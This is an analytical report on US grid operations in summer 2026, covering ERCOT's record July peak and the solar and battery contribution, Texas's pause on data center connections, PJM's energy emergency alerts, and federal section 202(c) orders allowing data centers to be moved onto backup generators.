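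The evidence for August is less direct. Heatmap News' *The Texas Grid Has Had a Boring Summer Thanks to Batteries* (2026) reported on 26 August that ERCOT had not asked the public to conserve electricity all summer. In 2023, ERCOT made six such appeals in the last week of August alone. Later reviews of the summer mention no emergency in the rest of the month.

As a precaution, ERCOT ordered 22 generating units to run for a combined 422 hours in July. Of those hours, 89% were to secure enough capacity and the rest were to relieve congested transmission lines.

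### The July record

In June, Dan Woodfin, ERCOT's vice president for system operations, told the board to expect a record summer peak of around 92,200 MW, according to Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* (2026). CultureMap San Antonio's *Power surge* (2026) reported that ERCOT put the chance of a grid emergency in July at 0.21%. The actual peak was about 1,100 MW below the forecast, whereas PJM's peak was far above its forecast. But ERCOT had planned for a hotter summer than 2025's, while PJM had assumed typical weather.

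Load reached 87.4 GW on 21 July, above the 2023 record of 85.5 GW, and rose by almost 4 GW the next day. Dallas reached 106°F on both days. But S&P Global's *Triple-digit high temperatures boost Texas power grid to new peakload records* (2026) gave a population-weighted average temperature of 91.5°F for 22 July, more than two degrees below the record set in July 2022. Analysts quoted in the article attributed much of the increase in demand to population growth, oil and gas production, and data centers.

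Reported figures for the 22 July peak range from 91,089 to 91,308 MW, a difference of only 0.24%. ERCOT's overview gives a preliminary peak of 91,134 MW but also states that load beat the 2023 record of 85,508 MW by 5,581 MW, which would make the peak 91,089 MW. The highest figure, from Grid Status, probably measures a shorter interval than the full hour used for the other two.

ERCOT dates the previous record to 10 August 2023, but FactSet (2026) gives it as 85,559 MW on 20 August 2024. ERCOT (2025) listed the August 2024 peak as 85,245 MW, slightly below the 2023 record, so FactSet may have used a different measure of load. The 2026 peak is a record by either measure.

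### Weekly averages and steady demand

Demand stayed high after the July heat wave. Mey (2026), in *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high*, reported that load averaged a record 74.5 GW over the week ending 22 August and 73.7 GW the week after. The highest weekly average before 2026 was 70.0 GW, in 2023. Average load exceeded that level in all six weeks ending between 25 July and 29 August.

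A weekly average includes nights and mornings, so it captures steady demand that a single peak cannot show. A factory or data center using 1 GW around the clock adds 1 GW to both the peak and the average. Air conditioners that use 1 GW for eight hours a day add as much to the peak but only a third as much to the average.

Between 2023 and 2026, ERCOT's peak demand rose by 5.6 GW and its highest weekly average by 4.5 GW. If all the growth had come from air conditioners running eight hours a day, the average would have risen by only about 1.9 GW. Much of the new demand therefore lasted well beyond the afternoon.

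That doesn't prove data centers caused it, since air conditioners also run longer when nights are hot. August was the third warmest on record in Dallas, 4.1°F above normal, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Temperature & Precipitation Review August 2026* (2026). The highest weekly average was also about 82% of the summer's peak in both years, so the new demand had roughly the same daily pattern as existing demand.

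June is better evidence of steady growth in demand because it had no extreme heat. Energy GPS's *ERCOT Battery-Adjusted Net Load* (2026) found that demand that month was well above its level in earlier years and had grown at all hours of the day.

Data centers account for some of this growth. FactSet found that the highest hourly load at two substations beside OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene had risen by a combined 400 MW since 2025. It called this the largest new load in Texas so far in 2026, but it also listed a liquefied natural gas plant and a steel mill as new loads.

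### How ERCOT met the 22 July peak

The table follows supply and prices through 22 July, in Central time.

| Time | Supply | Real-time price |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | Solar output reaches a high of 33,634 MW | – |
| 5–6 p.m., peak load | Gas supplies about 48% (44 GW) and solar 32% (28.7 GW); batteries are charging, on net | Below $30 per MWh at ERCOT's North Hub |
| 8 p.m. | Batteries supply 11,400 MW, second only to gas | – |
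| 9 p.m. | Batteries still supply 11.9% of load | – |
| Late evening | Battery output falls | Up to $378 per MWh for five minutes |

The fuel shares at the peak come from Mey. Most of the solar and battery figures come from *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low* (Wamsted and Feaster, 2026). Wamsted and Feaster work for the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group that favors a shift to renewable energy.

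When load peaked that day, so much power was available that batteries as a group were still charging, University of Texas energy researcher Joshua Rhodes told S&P Global. They discharged as solar faded, reaching 11,980 MW that evening, a record at the time. They passed that record several times in August, reaching about 13,256 MW at 7:45 p.m. on 23 August.

The highest real-time price of the day came late in the evening, hours after load peaked, as battery output fell. Even then, prices were far below those of the previous record day. S&P Global put the North Hub price during the 2023 peak hour at nearly $2,400 per MWh. Wamsted and Feaster counted 75 days from June through September 2023 when the day-ahead price exceeded $125, compared with five days in the same months of 2026.

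### Did solar and batteries make the difference?

The case for solar is strong. It supplied nearly 29 GW at the 2026 peak, up from about 10 GW at the 2023 peak.

| (GW) | 10 August 2023 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak load | 85.5 | 91.1 |
| Solar output | 10 | 28.7 |
| Load minus solar | 75.5 | 62.4 |

Load grew by 5.6 GW, but the load left for other sources to meet fell by about 13 GW. This explains how ERCOT could have power to spare at the peak.

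Gas was still the largest source of electricity, and ERCOT could not have served the load without it. Texas gas was also about a third cheaper than the five-year average for that date, which helped keep prices down but did not add generating capacity. FactSet found that ERCOT had added 60 GW of capacity since the start of 2022, compared with 22 GW in PJM. S&P Global's figures imply that solar and batteries made up about 50 GW of ERCOT's total.

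That leaves roughly 10 GW for all other new plants, less than the 11.4 GW that batteries delivered at 8 p.m. on 22 July. Without batteries, ERCOT would have had to replace that output, which was almost twice the demand response that PJM called on 2 July. Idle gas plants might have replaced some of it, so it isn't certain that ERCOT would have had an emergency.

Woodfin and Collins (2025) reported in *Summer 2025 Operational and Market Review* that batteries discharged more on some evenings in 2025 to make up for frequent forced outages at gas, coal and other thermal plants.

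Wind probably contributed less. Gas and solar together covered 80% of the 22 July peak, leaving about 18 GW for wind, coal, nuclear and smaller sources combined. Wind alone had reached 29 GW on 29 June. Low wind can still contribute to an emergency, as it did on 6 September 2023, when ERCOT declared an EEA 2 even though load did not set a record that day.

It also helped that the July heat wave was short. Thunderstorms reached Houston late on 22 July, and the remains of a tropical storm were due the next day. Dallas was only 1.4°F above normal for the month, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Temperature & Precipitation Review July 2026* (2026).

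The August heat lasted much longer than July's. Daily peaks averaged 87.8 GW that month, and all but five exceeded the 2023 record. The short duration of the July heat therefore can't explain why ERCOT avoided an emergency all summer. However, Modo Energy found that the average gap between a day's highest and lowest hourly real-time prices more than doubled from July to August, and that prices spiked on five days in the second half of August.

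**Large customers' own cuts** are harder to measure. Texas bases part of their transmission charges on how much power they use when load peaks in each month from June through September. Many try to predict those peaks and cut back, even when the grid has plenty of power. The *Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) from Texas RE, the state's regional reliability body, estimated that during peak hours in summer 2025, cryptocurrency miners cut their use by about 3 GW and customers avoiding these charges cut theirs by up to 1.5 GW.

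If customers made similar cuts on 22 July, load could have reached about 95.6 GW without them, and ERCOT would have needed another 4.5 GW at the peak. Batteries were still charging and prices were below $30 per MWh, so it probably had enough power to cover the difference. After the peak, customers have less reason to keep their use down, even though solar output is still falling.

ERCOT's management may also have helped. Campbell Faulkner, of the commodity broker OTC Global Holdings, credited ERCOT's scheduling of plant maintenance and a market change called real-time co-optimization. Under this change, ERCOT has used software since December 2025 to choose in real time which plants and batteries should supply energy and which should hold reserves. This makes it easier to shift spare capacity to where it is most useful, but it doesn't replace solar power after dark or recharge empty batteries.

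The evidence suggests that solar and batteries were the main reason Texas avoided an emergency. Solar prevented a shortage at the afternoon peak, and batteries gave ERCOT time to meet evening demand with its other plants.

### Governor Abbott's halt on data center connections

On 3 August, Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission of Texas and ERCOT to audit all data centers seeking to connect to the grid before approving any more. In his letter, Abbott (2026) cited requests for about 474 GW of new demand, more than five times ERCOT's record load, with about 90% of it from data centers. He warned that growth on that scale could endanger the grid. He also complained that some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use.

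The letter warned about future load and did not claim that data centers had caused a shortage in July. The 474 GW figure probably overstates future load by a wide margin. Utility Dive (2026) noted that many of the requests may be speculative or duplicates, because a developer can ask for power at several sites before choosing one.

On 10 June, Abbott had also told regulators to protect households from the cost of data center expansion. The August order required each project to disclose its owners, tax breaks, electricity and water use, plans for on-site generation, and measures to limit noise and other effects on neighbors.

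ERCOT responded the same day by postponing "Batch Zero", its first group study of large customers waiting to connect. E&E News reported in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold* that projects in this group could get most of the power available on the grid through 2032, while later applicants might have to wait years for new transmission lines.

ERCOT also stopped giving final approval to data centers and cryptocurrency facilities of 75 MW or more. In a presentation on 20 August, ERCOT (2026) identified 17 large loads that were waiting only for that approval. Their combined peak demand would reach 6,608 MW over five years.

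Under the moratorium, projects between 25 and 75 MW could still connect, as could large customers other than data centers and cryptocurrency facilities. ERCOT had also already approved 9,456 MW of large loads but had observed at most 4,370 MW of that in use in July, so those customers could add up to about 5 GW without a new approval.

The audit has two parts. The first checks whether large projects meet the rules for Batch Zero, including those on site control, financial security and construction contracts. ERCOT planned to inspect some sites itself and disqualify projects that failed or did not respond. The second part collects the community information Abbott requested and also covers projects between 25 and 75 MW. By mid-September, ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

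ERCOT is due to file both reports on 10 December, a week before the commission meets to consider them. Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, said in August that ERCOT would miss the 9 April 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero study and had not yet set a new date.

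## August and the heat wave that ran into September

August was calmer than July on the grids outside Texas. PJM logged no energy emergency from 1 to 28 August, and there is no sign of one that month at the other large operators. The next emergency came during a heat wave that began on 31 August. PJM was at EEA 1 from 1 to 3 September but went no higher.

### PJM's August log

PJM's August log, which runs to 28 August, contains no message with an EEA level in its name. Most of PJM's emergency messages include the level in their names, according to a list of message types that PJM (2026) published in July, so a declaration is easy to find. The table compares those four weeks with July, using a monthly count PJM (2026) presented on 6 August.

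| PJM procedure | July | 1–28 August |
|---|---|---|
| Hot Weather Alerts | 4 | 4 |
| EEA 1 alerts | 6 | 0 |
| Calls for pre-emergency demand response | 6 | 0 |
| Calls for emergency demand response | 2 | 0 |
| Local load relief warnings | 104 | 26 |
| Shared reserve events | 6 | 4 |

PJM issued four Hot Weather Alerts in August, as many as in July, so the number of these alerts is a poor guide to how close a grid is to a shortage. Three of the August alerts were for 9, 10 and 11 August and covered only the mid-Atlantic and Dominion's zone. The highest forecast in PJM's *Hot Weather Alert Issued for Aug. 9-11* (2026) was 146,541 MW, about 10 GW below the peak PJM had expected for the summer. PJM issued the fourth alert on 28 August for the heat wave at the end of the month.

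On 20 August PJM scheduled a half-hour test of a 5% voltage reduction across its whole region. PJM would otherwise take this step at EEA 2, but it told its members that no emergency existed.

Large plants and lines still failed in August. PJM shared reserves with other northeastern grids after four losses of 500 to 1,250 MW. Two nuclear units failed within 12 hours of each other on 3 August, one in Connecticut and the other apparently at the Darlington plant in Ontario. The largest loss came at 3:25 p.m. on 19 August, when New York lost 1,250 MW from Quebec. The cause was almost certainly a failure of the Champlain Hudson line, which must have returned to service after its July outage. The loss was three times the margin NYISO had expected for the summer, but PJM shared reserves for only 24 minutes.

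Northern Virginia's transmission problem also continued. Of the 26 local load relief warnings, 19 concerned one line near Gainesville, and PJM issued them on 18 different days. As on 2 July, PJM's only remaining option if other equipment failed was to cut power to local customers.

### Other grids in August

The evidence for other operators is less complete. MISO's (2026) presentation to Missouri regulators on 19 August describes the operator's emergency levels and lists no August declarations. But it also leaves out the July emergency, so it is weak evidence that August had none.

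SPP kept its conservative operations advisory for the West until the start of 6 August, but both energy emergencies there had been in July. Demand in the East was falling, and Micek reported that SPP expected load there to stay below 50 GW into early August, more than 8 GW under the July record.

The main signs of trouble in New York and New England are the plant and line failures recorded in PJM's log. PJM's help ended within half an hour each time, which suggests that the affected grids replaced the lost power quickly.

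California had rolling blackouts during a heat wave in 2020 but has since added large amounts of solar and batteries. In an August Axios article, *The grid's extreme heat problem is changing*, Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, called the state "basically in a good situation". Through July, clean energy met or exceeded demand on California's main grid for an average of 6.8 hours a day, up from 0.4 hours in 2022. These figures help explain why a shortage was less likely, but they don't show which alerts the operator issued.

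Evidence is thinnest for the Southeast, where large utilities such as Southern Company and the Tennessee Valley Authority balance their own grids. Around 1 September, PJM was exporting power to hotter areas to its south and west, which indicates high demand there but doesn't show that any utility declared an emergency.

A short EEA 1 on one of these grids could have gone unnoticed outside the industry, but an EEA 2 would probably have brought public appeals to save electricity.

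### 1 September: demand response after the peak

On 28 August, PJM's *Hot Weather Alert Issued for Aug. 31 Through Sept. 2* (2026) forecast that load would rise from 148,706 MW on 31 August to 155,821 MW on 2 September. The second figure was close to the peak PJM had expected for the entire summer.

PJM's load forecast for 1 September was accurate to within 1%. PJM had expected 153,599 MW, and load averaged 152,518 MW in the highest hour. PJM still declared EEA 1 for that day.

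Bryson (2026), in *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, asked the Department of Energy for an emergency order because of high demand, power plant outages and "significant firm export obligations". PJM had committed every available generator. Bryson expected the emergency conditions to last until at least 4 September, and possibly through the Labor Day weekend.

He also described a transmission problem that milder weather had made worse. Temperatures had dropped in parts of northern PJM, so customers there were using less power. That left more for the hotter south, but the lines between the two areas could not carry all of it.

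The table follows the evening in Eastern time. The two demand response deadlines assume that PJM gave customers the usual notice.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:15 p.m. | PJM calls on the 60-minute and 120-minute demand response groups in five zones |
| 5:30 p.m. | Load peaks at about 152,800 MW |
| 6:15 p.m. | Deadline for the 60-minute group |
| 7:15 p.m. | Deadline for the 120-minute group |
| About 7:40 p.m. | The sun sets in Washington |
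| 10 p.m. | The demand response period ends |
| 10:44 p.m. | PJM announces that it has the federal order |

PJM called these customers too late to lower the 5:30 peak. According to PJM Inside Lines, the purpose was to reduce demand through the later peak in net load and to help manage the overloaded lines. PJM's *Posting 105472* (2026) lists the zones as Baltimore, Washington, Dominion, American Electric Power (AEP) and Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), though Bryson's letter had mentioned only the first three. AEP's territory stretches from Michigan to Virginia, and ComEd serves northern Illinois, so the measure reached well beyond the Washington area.

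PJM called only on pre-emergency customers, whereas on 2 July it had needed the emergency group as well.

### The blackout warnings and the storms

The federal order, like those for the July heat waves, covered emission-limited plants and large customers' backup generators. PJM announced the order 44 minutes after the demand response period ended, too late to help with that evening's peak.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps the Mid-Atlantic Powered During Hot Weather Conditions* (2026) presented the order as a way to reduce the risk of blackouts. Energy Secretary Chris Wright blamed the previous administration's "energy subtraction policies" for weakening the grid. Bryson's letter did not mention plant closures. The lines south were already full, so more plants in northern PJM would have done little to help the Washington area that evening.

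The next morning, McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Blackout risk rises as heat wave stresses largest US electric grids* that the risk of outages would grow that day from the Midwest to the mid-Atlantic. PJM was only at EEA 1 at the time.

MISO, also preparing for a difficult day, expected load of about 121 GW, roughly the same as on 30 June, according to Insurance Journal's *Blackout Risk Rises as Heat Wave Stresses Largest US Electric Grids* (2026). MISO warned of tight conditions and raised its reserve requirement to guard against plant failures and congested lines. The article did not say that MISO had declared an energy emergency. In the Missouri Ozarks, the Howell-Oregon Electric Cooperative advised customers to unplug unused chargers and appliances and consider raising their thermostats.

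Storms then crossed PJM's territory, and load on 2 September reached only 141,533 MW, according to PJM (2026). That was 14,288 MW below the forecast made five days earlier. PJM had cut its forecast to 143,241 MW by 4 p.m., which was still about 1,700 MW too high. The day was much easier than the one before it, although it had looked like the worst of the heat wave.

PJM (2026) expected load to return to about 152,500 MW on 3 September, after the storms, and issued another EEA 1 alert for that day. It extended the Hot Weather Alert to 4 September, when it forecast a peak of 146,265 MW. PJM's updates for 2 and 3 September list no further calls for demand response, and load never rose above its 1 September peak. The federal order expired at the end of 8 September.

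### Why late-summer heat can be as hard to manage

The 1 September peak was about 15 GW below PJM's unrestricted peak on 2 July, but PJM still needed demand response, partly because the sun set earlier. Sunset in Washington is about an hour earlier on 1 September than on 2 July, so solar output fades closer to the time of peak load. PJM timed its demand response for the hours around and after sunset, which supports this explanation, but its review did not give solar output for 1 September, so the size of the effect is unclear.

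The other common explanation is autumn maintenance. Plant owners repair their equipment in spring and autumn, when demand is usually low, so a hot spell then can leave an operator with too few available plants. The table compares 2 July with both September hot spells as a test of this explanation.

| (MW) | 2 July | 1 September | 17 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak load | 168,158 | 152,800 | 127,000 |
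| Generation out | 18,363 | 15,502 | 37,916 |
| Load plus outages | 186,521 | 168,302 | 164,916 |

The July load is the unrestricted estimate. The September outage figures are the highest for each hot spell, from 31 August and 18 September.

Outages on 1 September were almost 3,000 MW lower than on 2 July, and the main maintenance season had not begun, so maintenance does not explain the emergency. PJM's outage percentages imply a total capacity of about 183,000 MW, which would have left nearly 15,000 MW after load and outages. Some of that had to cover exports and reserves, some was solar capacity that was producing less as the sun went down, and some could not be delivered because transmission lines were full. PJM didn't give the size of its exports, so the effect of each factor can't be calculated.

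The second hot spell fits the maintenance explanation much better. Between the two events, peak load fell by about 26 GW, but outages rose by more than 22 GW, offsetting most of that drop. PJM (2026) issued an EEA 1 alert for 17 September and cited both unusually warm weather and planned maintenance. It also called on demand response earlier in the day than it had on 1 September.

PJM can postpone some of this work, but the equipment needs it before winter. "We can't simply defer them indefinitely," Dajewski told PJM's Operating Committee of the outages. The same conflict returned in October, when PJM extended an EEA 1 alert through the 14th because of unusually warm weather during planned outages, and recalled equipment from maintenance for that day (PJM, *Operations Update*, 2026).

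Longer hot seasons could make such conflicts more common. According to Axios, a 2024 study of Texas co-authored by University of Texas researcher Michael Webber found that the mild period in spring moved earlier by 2.4 days per decade from 1959 to 2022, or about 15 days in total. The mild period in autumn moved later by 1.1 days per decade, or about 7 days in total. The researchers projected that by the mid-2040s the two periods would meet around December and January, when taking plants out of service would leave Texas more exposed to extreme cold.

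## Federal orders to move data centers onto backup generators

For its heat emergencies in July and September, PJM obtained orders from the US Department of Energy that let it run power plants beyond the limits in their pollution permits, which it did in both July heat waves. The orders also let PJM tell data centers and other large customers to switch to their own backup generators. PJM warned twice in July that it might do this, but never did.

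### What section 202(c) allows

The orders rest on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. In an emergency, the section lets the Secretary of Energy order almost any temporary change in how the electricity system runs. An emergency can be a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity, fuel, power plants or transmission lines. The Congressional Research Service report *Federal Power Act* (2026) lists 39 events from 2000 to 1 October 2026 that led to such orders, 23 of them weather-related.

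During a heat wave, a grid operator or utility normally asks for the order. The process can be quick and informal. SPP made its late July request verbally, and the department approved PJM's September request on the day PJM submitted it.

The department can also act without a request. Since May 2025 it has repeatedly ordered aging power plants to stay open past their retirement dates. One of them is Craig Unit 1, the Colorado coal unit that failed shortly before SPP's emergency. By March 2026 the trade magazine POWER had counted more than 40 orders and extensions, some delaying retirements and others responding to immediate shortages.

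In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open. The court limited the department's authority to "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response". The heat orders probably meet that test, because operators asked for them within days of an expected shortage and each lasted nine days or less before any extension.

Orders that may conflict with environmental rules can last up to 90 days, and the department can renew them. Amendments passed in 2015 effectively waive those rules for a plant that has to break them to obey an order. The department must limit these orders to the hours needed for the emergency and keep environmental harm as low as practicable.

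In its July order for SPP, the Department of Energy also excluded emergency operation from limits based on rolling averages, citing its decision from February. For example, if a permit allows a generator to run for 500 hours in any 12 months and it runs for 20 hours under an order, those 20 hours don't count toward the 500.

### The heat orders of 2026

A permit waiver applies to a list of power plants, which the operator can update as conditions change. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) shows that PJM updated its list five times from 30 June to 4 July. One update came at 5:15 p.m. on 2 July, 15 minutes after PJM declared EEA 2. According to Dajewski, 17 of the 51 plants covered ran above their limits.

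PJM had to report use of the waiver to the department every day. In its report for 6 July, PJM (2026) listed 24 hours for a unit at the Cordova plant and one hour for a unit at Wagner. PJM's last energy emergency of that heat wave had ended three days earlier, so some plants relied on the waiver after the emergency was over.

On 22 January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would let them use backup generators at noncritical sites if ordinary power plants could not meet demand. ERCOT received the first such order two days later. PJM and Duke Energy, a utility that runs its own grid in the Carolinas, received theirs on 26 January.

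The first of these orders for hot weather came in May, when PJM expected to have less than 5,800 MW of reserves, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026). *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* (Zhang, 2026) quoted PJM's concern about several days of extreme heat in Maryland and Virginia.

The table lists the orders for hot weather from May to October, based on the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). Orders marked "permits" allowed power plants to exceed their permit limits, and orders marked "backup" allowed the grid operator to call on large customers' generators.

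| Date issued | Operator | Powers | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | PJM | Backup | 20 May |
| 11 June | Duke | Permits | 12 June |
| 30 June | PJM | Permits | 3 July, extended to 6 July |
| 30 June | PJM | Backup | 3 July, extended to 7 July |
| 2 July | Duke | Permits | 6 July |
| 14 July | PJM | Both | 21 July |
| 20 July | SPP | Both | 21 July |
| 26 July | SPP | Both | 3 August, extended to 10 August |
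| 1 September | PJM | Both | 8 September |
| 3 September | Duke | Both | 8 September |
| 17 September | PJM | Both | 18 September |
| 18 September | Duke | Both | 21 September |
| 12 October | PJM | Both | 16 October |

Autumn maintenance also contributed to the last two PJM orders. The Congressional Research Service classifies the 17 September order as a response to a generation shortage, not a heat wave.

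The orders are a poor guide to where power was scarcest. MISO reached EEA 2 on 15 July without one. PJM had an order that day but stayed at EEA 1 and was exporting power to MISO. SPP's first order took effect only after its EEA 3 had ended.

### From request to action in PJM

In January PJM had the authority to use backup generators, but its spokesperson, Jeffrey Shields, told Utility Dive that it was still working out which customers had generators, how they were connected and how fast they could switch. PJM added a formal procedure for using the generators to its emergency manual on 24 June (PJM, 2026) and applied for the first summer order three days later.

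The table compares the procedure with what happened on 2 July, in Eastern time.

| Step | PJM's procedure | Early July heat wave |
|---|---|---|
| Request | PJM tells the department that it may need backup generators to avoid load shedding | 27 June |
| Order | The department gives its approval, and PJM notifies the companies that own transmission lines | 30 June |
| Other measures | PJM calls on demand response, declares EEA 2 and orders all available plants to run | 2 July, 11:30 a.m. to 5:36 p.m. |
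| Warning | PJM tells transmission owners how much load may have to switch | 2 July, 5:32 p.m. |
| Action | Large customers have 15 minutes to switch to their generators | None |
| Load shedding warning | PJM issues this together with the action | None |

The 15 minutes start with the action. The earlier warning gives customers time to prepare but does not require them to switch to backup generators. On 2 July PJM issued the warning four minutes before its order to run all available plants, although the manual places the warning after that order. The manual allows steps to overlap when conditions change quickly.

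PJM contacts transmission owners, who work with local utilities to reach the data centers. It does not control the generators directly. Before an action, the transmission owners must also report how many megawatts could switch to backup generators within 15 minutes. One commenter on a draft of the procedure wanted the manual to include a table of these amounts. PJM (2026) declined because it expected the numbers to change with each event.

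Under the draft, utilities were to disconnect large customers remotely or by sending staff to open switches. In the final version, utilities pass on the instruction and customers switch to backup generators themselves. But PJM's Bryson asked the department in his 27 June application to make clear that utilities could disconnect large customers. The department's 3 July extension let PJM call on utilities to carry out the order "as needed" but did not mention disconnection, so it is unclear what would happen if a data center refused to switch.

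Bryson's application defined a large load as a site with peak demand of at least 50 MW at one connection point. The orders exempt hospitals, 911 centers, water treatment plants, air traffic control and other critical services.

PJM would require data centers to switch to backup generators before it reduced voltage on local distribution lines, a step that affects households. It delays voltage reduction because the resulting drop in demand counts toward its contingency reserves.

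In a regional shortage, PJM would first move large customers onto backup generators in the zones with the greatest power shortfalls. PJM would be at Energy Emergency Alert level 3 (EEA 3) at that point, because a load shedding warning accompanies this step. In a transmission emergency, it would choose customers based on how much moving them to backup generators would relieve the overloaded equipment.

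Both July warnings were for transmission emergencies, which do not trigger an EEA under PJM's manual. The orders allow PJM to use the generators only during EEA 3 or as a last resort before it. But the department describes that point as "before firm load interruption," so the orders probably cover local load shedding too.

### Did any data centers have to switch?

On 2 July, Semafor's *US heat wave strains grid* (2026) incorrectly reported that the department had "ordered data centers to use backup generators". The department had authorized PJM to give that instruction, but PJM never gave it. According to Micek, PJM said on 10 July that the action "was not needed and was never issued".

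The wording of the orders may have contributed to the mistake. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), the 3 July extension, contains a sentence requiring backup generators to operate, but that sentence applies only to generators that PJM calls on under the order's preceding paragraph.

SPP had not used its authority by late July either, Hoplamazian reported in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*. SPP probably did not use it during the extension to 10 August, because there is no sign that it declared an energy emergency in August.

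PJM almost certainly did not use backup generators in the heat wave of early September. Its procedure requires it to reach EEA 2 and call on emergency demand response before using them, but it stayed at EEA 1 and called only on pre-emergency demand response. There is less evidence about whether Duke used them. On 1 October, the Congressional Research Service still described the use of backup generators under the orders as unclear.

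The American Public Power Association reported that backup generation ran in Florida in February under emergency orders issued during unusually cold weather. The department's descriptions of those orders refer to generating units in utilities' service areas and do not mention data centers.

How close PJM came to using the generators on 2 July is disputed. In its 3 July order, the Department of Energy cited PJM's application as evidence that conditions that evening had "nearly compelled" their use. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *The Grid Worked, PJM's Excuses Did Not* (2026) argued that PJM had exaggerated the danger. It calculated that PJM had about 6,500 MW more reserves than required during the hottest hours, and 55% more than required even when the margin was smallest.

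Both accounts could be correct. The association looked at reserves for the whole region, while PJM issued the warning because of transmission limits around Washington and northern Virginia, which spare plants farther west could not relieve. The 6,500 MW surplus was only slightly larger than the 6,113 MW of demand response PJM expected that day, so PJM would have had little to spare without those paid cuts in electricity use.

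### How much backup generation is there?

The Department of Energy estimated in its 26 July announcement, *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Across 17 States Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026), that more than 35 GW of unused backup generation was available nationwide. It gave no source or breakdown. Wright had used the same figure in January.

Analysts at the research firm Capstone estimated that much less capacity could be available, only 9 GW, Utility Dive reported in January. Their estimate used data from the federal Energy Information Administration and included generators owned by utilities and independent power producers. Some of the 9 GW was already in demand response programs, so an operator would have used it before turning to a federal order. Capstone's figure could be too low if the federal data miss generators on customers' sites.

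Both figures are far above what one operator could use. PJM serves about a fifth of the US population, so a proportional share would be about 7 GW of the department's estimate, or 1.8 GW of Capstone's. PJM's actual share may be larger because its territory includes northern Virginia's data centers.

An incident in late July suggests that the amount in PJM is substantial. Hoplamazian reported that a group of facilities in northern Virginia abruptly switched from the grid to backup power, removing about 3% of electricity demand. If that means 3% of PJM's load, and the load was 130 GW, they moved nearly 4 GW, which would be more than twice PJM's proportional share of Capstone's estimate.

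Several practical limits would still reduce what PJM could count on:

- **Customer load:** Most backup generators supply only their own site. A data center with 100 MW of generators that is using 60 MW can relieve the grid of only 60 MW by switching.
- **Location:** In a transmission emergency, only generators on the right side of the overloaded lines help. Northern Virginia's are well placed for the problem PJM had in July, but generators in Illinois would not be.
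- **Controls:** Capstone noted that operators had no mechanism for dispatching these generators. PJM's June procedure provides one, but it depends on several companies passing on a message within 15 minutes.
- **Fuel:** PJM's July warnings each lasted less than three hours, which should be manageable for equipment meant to cover a blackout. Several evenings in a row could require new diesel deliveries.
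- **Permits and exemptions:** The orders lift permit limits temporarily, but they also exclude hospitals and other critical sites, where many backup generators are. The department did not say whether its estimate leaves these out.

PJM could therefore probably gain a few gigawatts if most large data centers responded. That would be significant in an emergency, comparable to part of its demand response, but the 35 GW figure is a poor guide to how much would be available in a particular place.

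### Household blackouts and data center reliability

The main argument for the orders is that a data center with working generators can disconnect from the grid without losing power, while most households can't. Bryson told the department that using backup generators could help PJM avoid cutting off residential customers. The department argues that this would save lives and reduce costs.

In its July announcement, the department also cited a $44 billion annual cost of power outages. That figure is a poor measure of what the orders could save, because it includes outages that weren't caused by supply shortages. For example, backup generators at data centers would not have prevented Con Edison's equipment failures in Queens.

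A data center that switches to backup generators relies on equipment it normally keeps in reserve. If a generator fails, the data center may have to return to the grid quickly or shut down some of its computers. It could also breach contracts that promise customers reliable service.

A data center that refuses to switch to its backup generators could still lose grid power if PJM has to shed load, and it would then have to start the same generators with less warning. The orders help households mainly when utilities would otherwise have cut off residential areas first.

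Capstone pointed out that backup generators outside demand response programs had no source of revenue for helping the grid. The orders allow costs to be recovered through electricity rates, but the generators they cover do not count as capacity resources, which can receive regular payments for being available. A data center that joins a demand response program in advance can be paid for switching to its backup generators.

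The northern Virginia incident also shows that switching to backup power can cause problems for the grid. When the facilities disconnected abruptly, the grid's frequency changed, and Reuters reported voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. An organized switch should be safer because PJM would know roughly how much load was disconnecting and when. PJM also reconnects large customers in stages under its procedure for transmission emergencies. But PJM has not yet tested an organized switch in a real emergency, and several gigawatts disconnecting within 15 minutes could still be hard to manage.

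### Diesel exhaust and repeated orders

Environmental groups object that the orders protect the grid at the expense of people who live near data centers. The Center for Progressive Reform's *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave* (2026) warned that most of the generators run on diesel and meet only Tier 2, a relatively weak federal emission standard. Maryland and some other places also give backup generators a lighter review than full-time power plants, because they expect the generators to run rarely. The group argued that states should reconsider the lighter review if emergency use becomes common.

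The group wrote before the department issued its 30 June order, and the final terms were narrower than some of the group's fears. It had warned that generators could run without time limits, but the order let PJM call on them only as a last resort before EEA 3 or during it. PJM had to tell the department within a day which generators it had used, and monitoring and reporting rules still applied as far as feasible.

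These limits do not remove the health concern. If PJM used the generators, many could start at once near homes on a hot evening, and their emissions would not count toward rolling permit limits. The harm would depend on how long they ran and how close people lived. In July, none ran under PJM's orders.

The permit waivers for power plants led to extra pollution, while pollution from data centers' emergency generators remained a risk. Generating units in PJM ran above their limits for a combined 1,799 hours during the two July heat waves. PJM did not publish the extra emissions in its operations reviews, so the health effects are hard to estimate.

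The Center for Progressive Reform was also concerned that emergency orders would become routine as data centers grew faster than power supply. From May to October, the department issued ten orders for backup generators, plus two extensions, which supports that concern. When it adopted its rules for section 202(c) in 1981, the department wrote that utilities should not treat emergency orders as a substitute for planning and had to solve long-term problems themselves.

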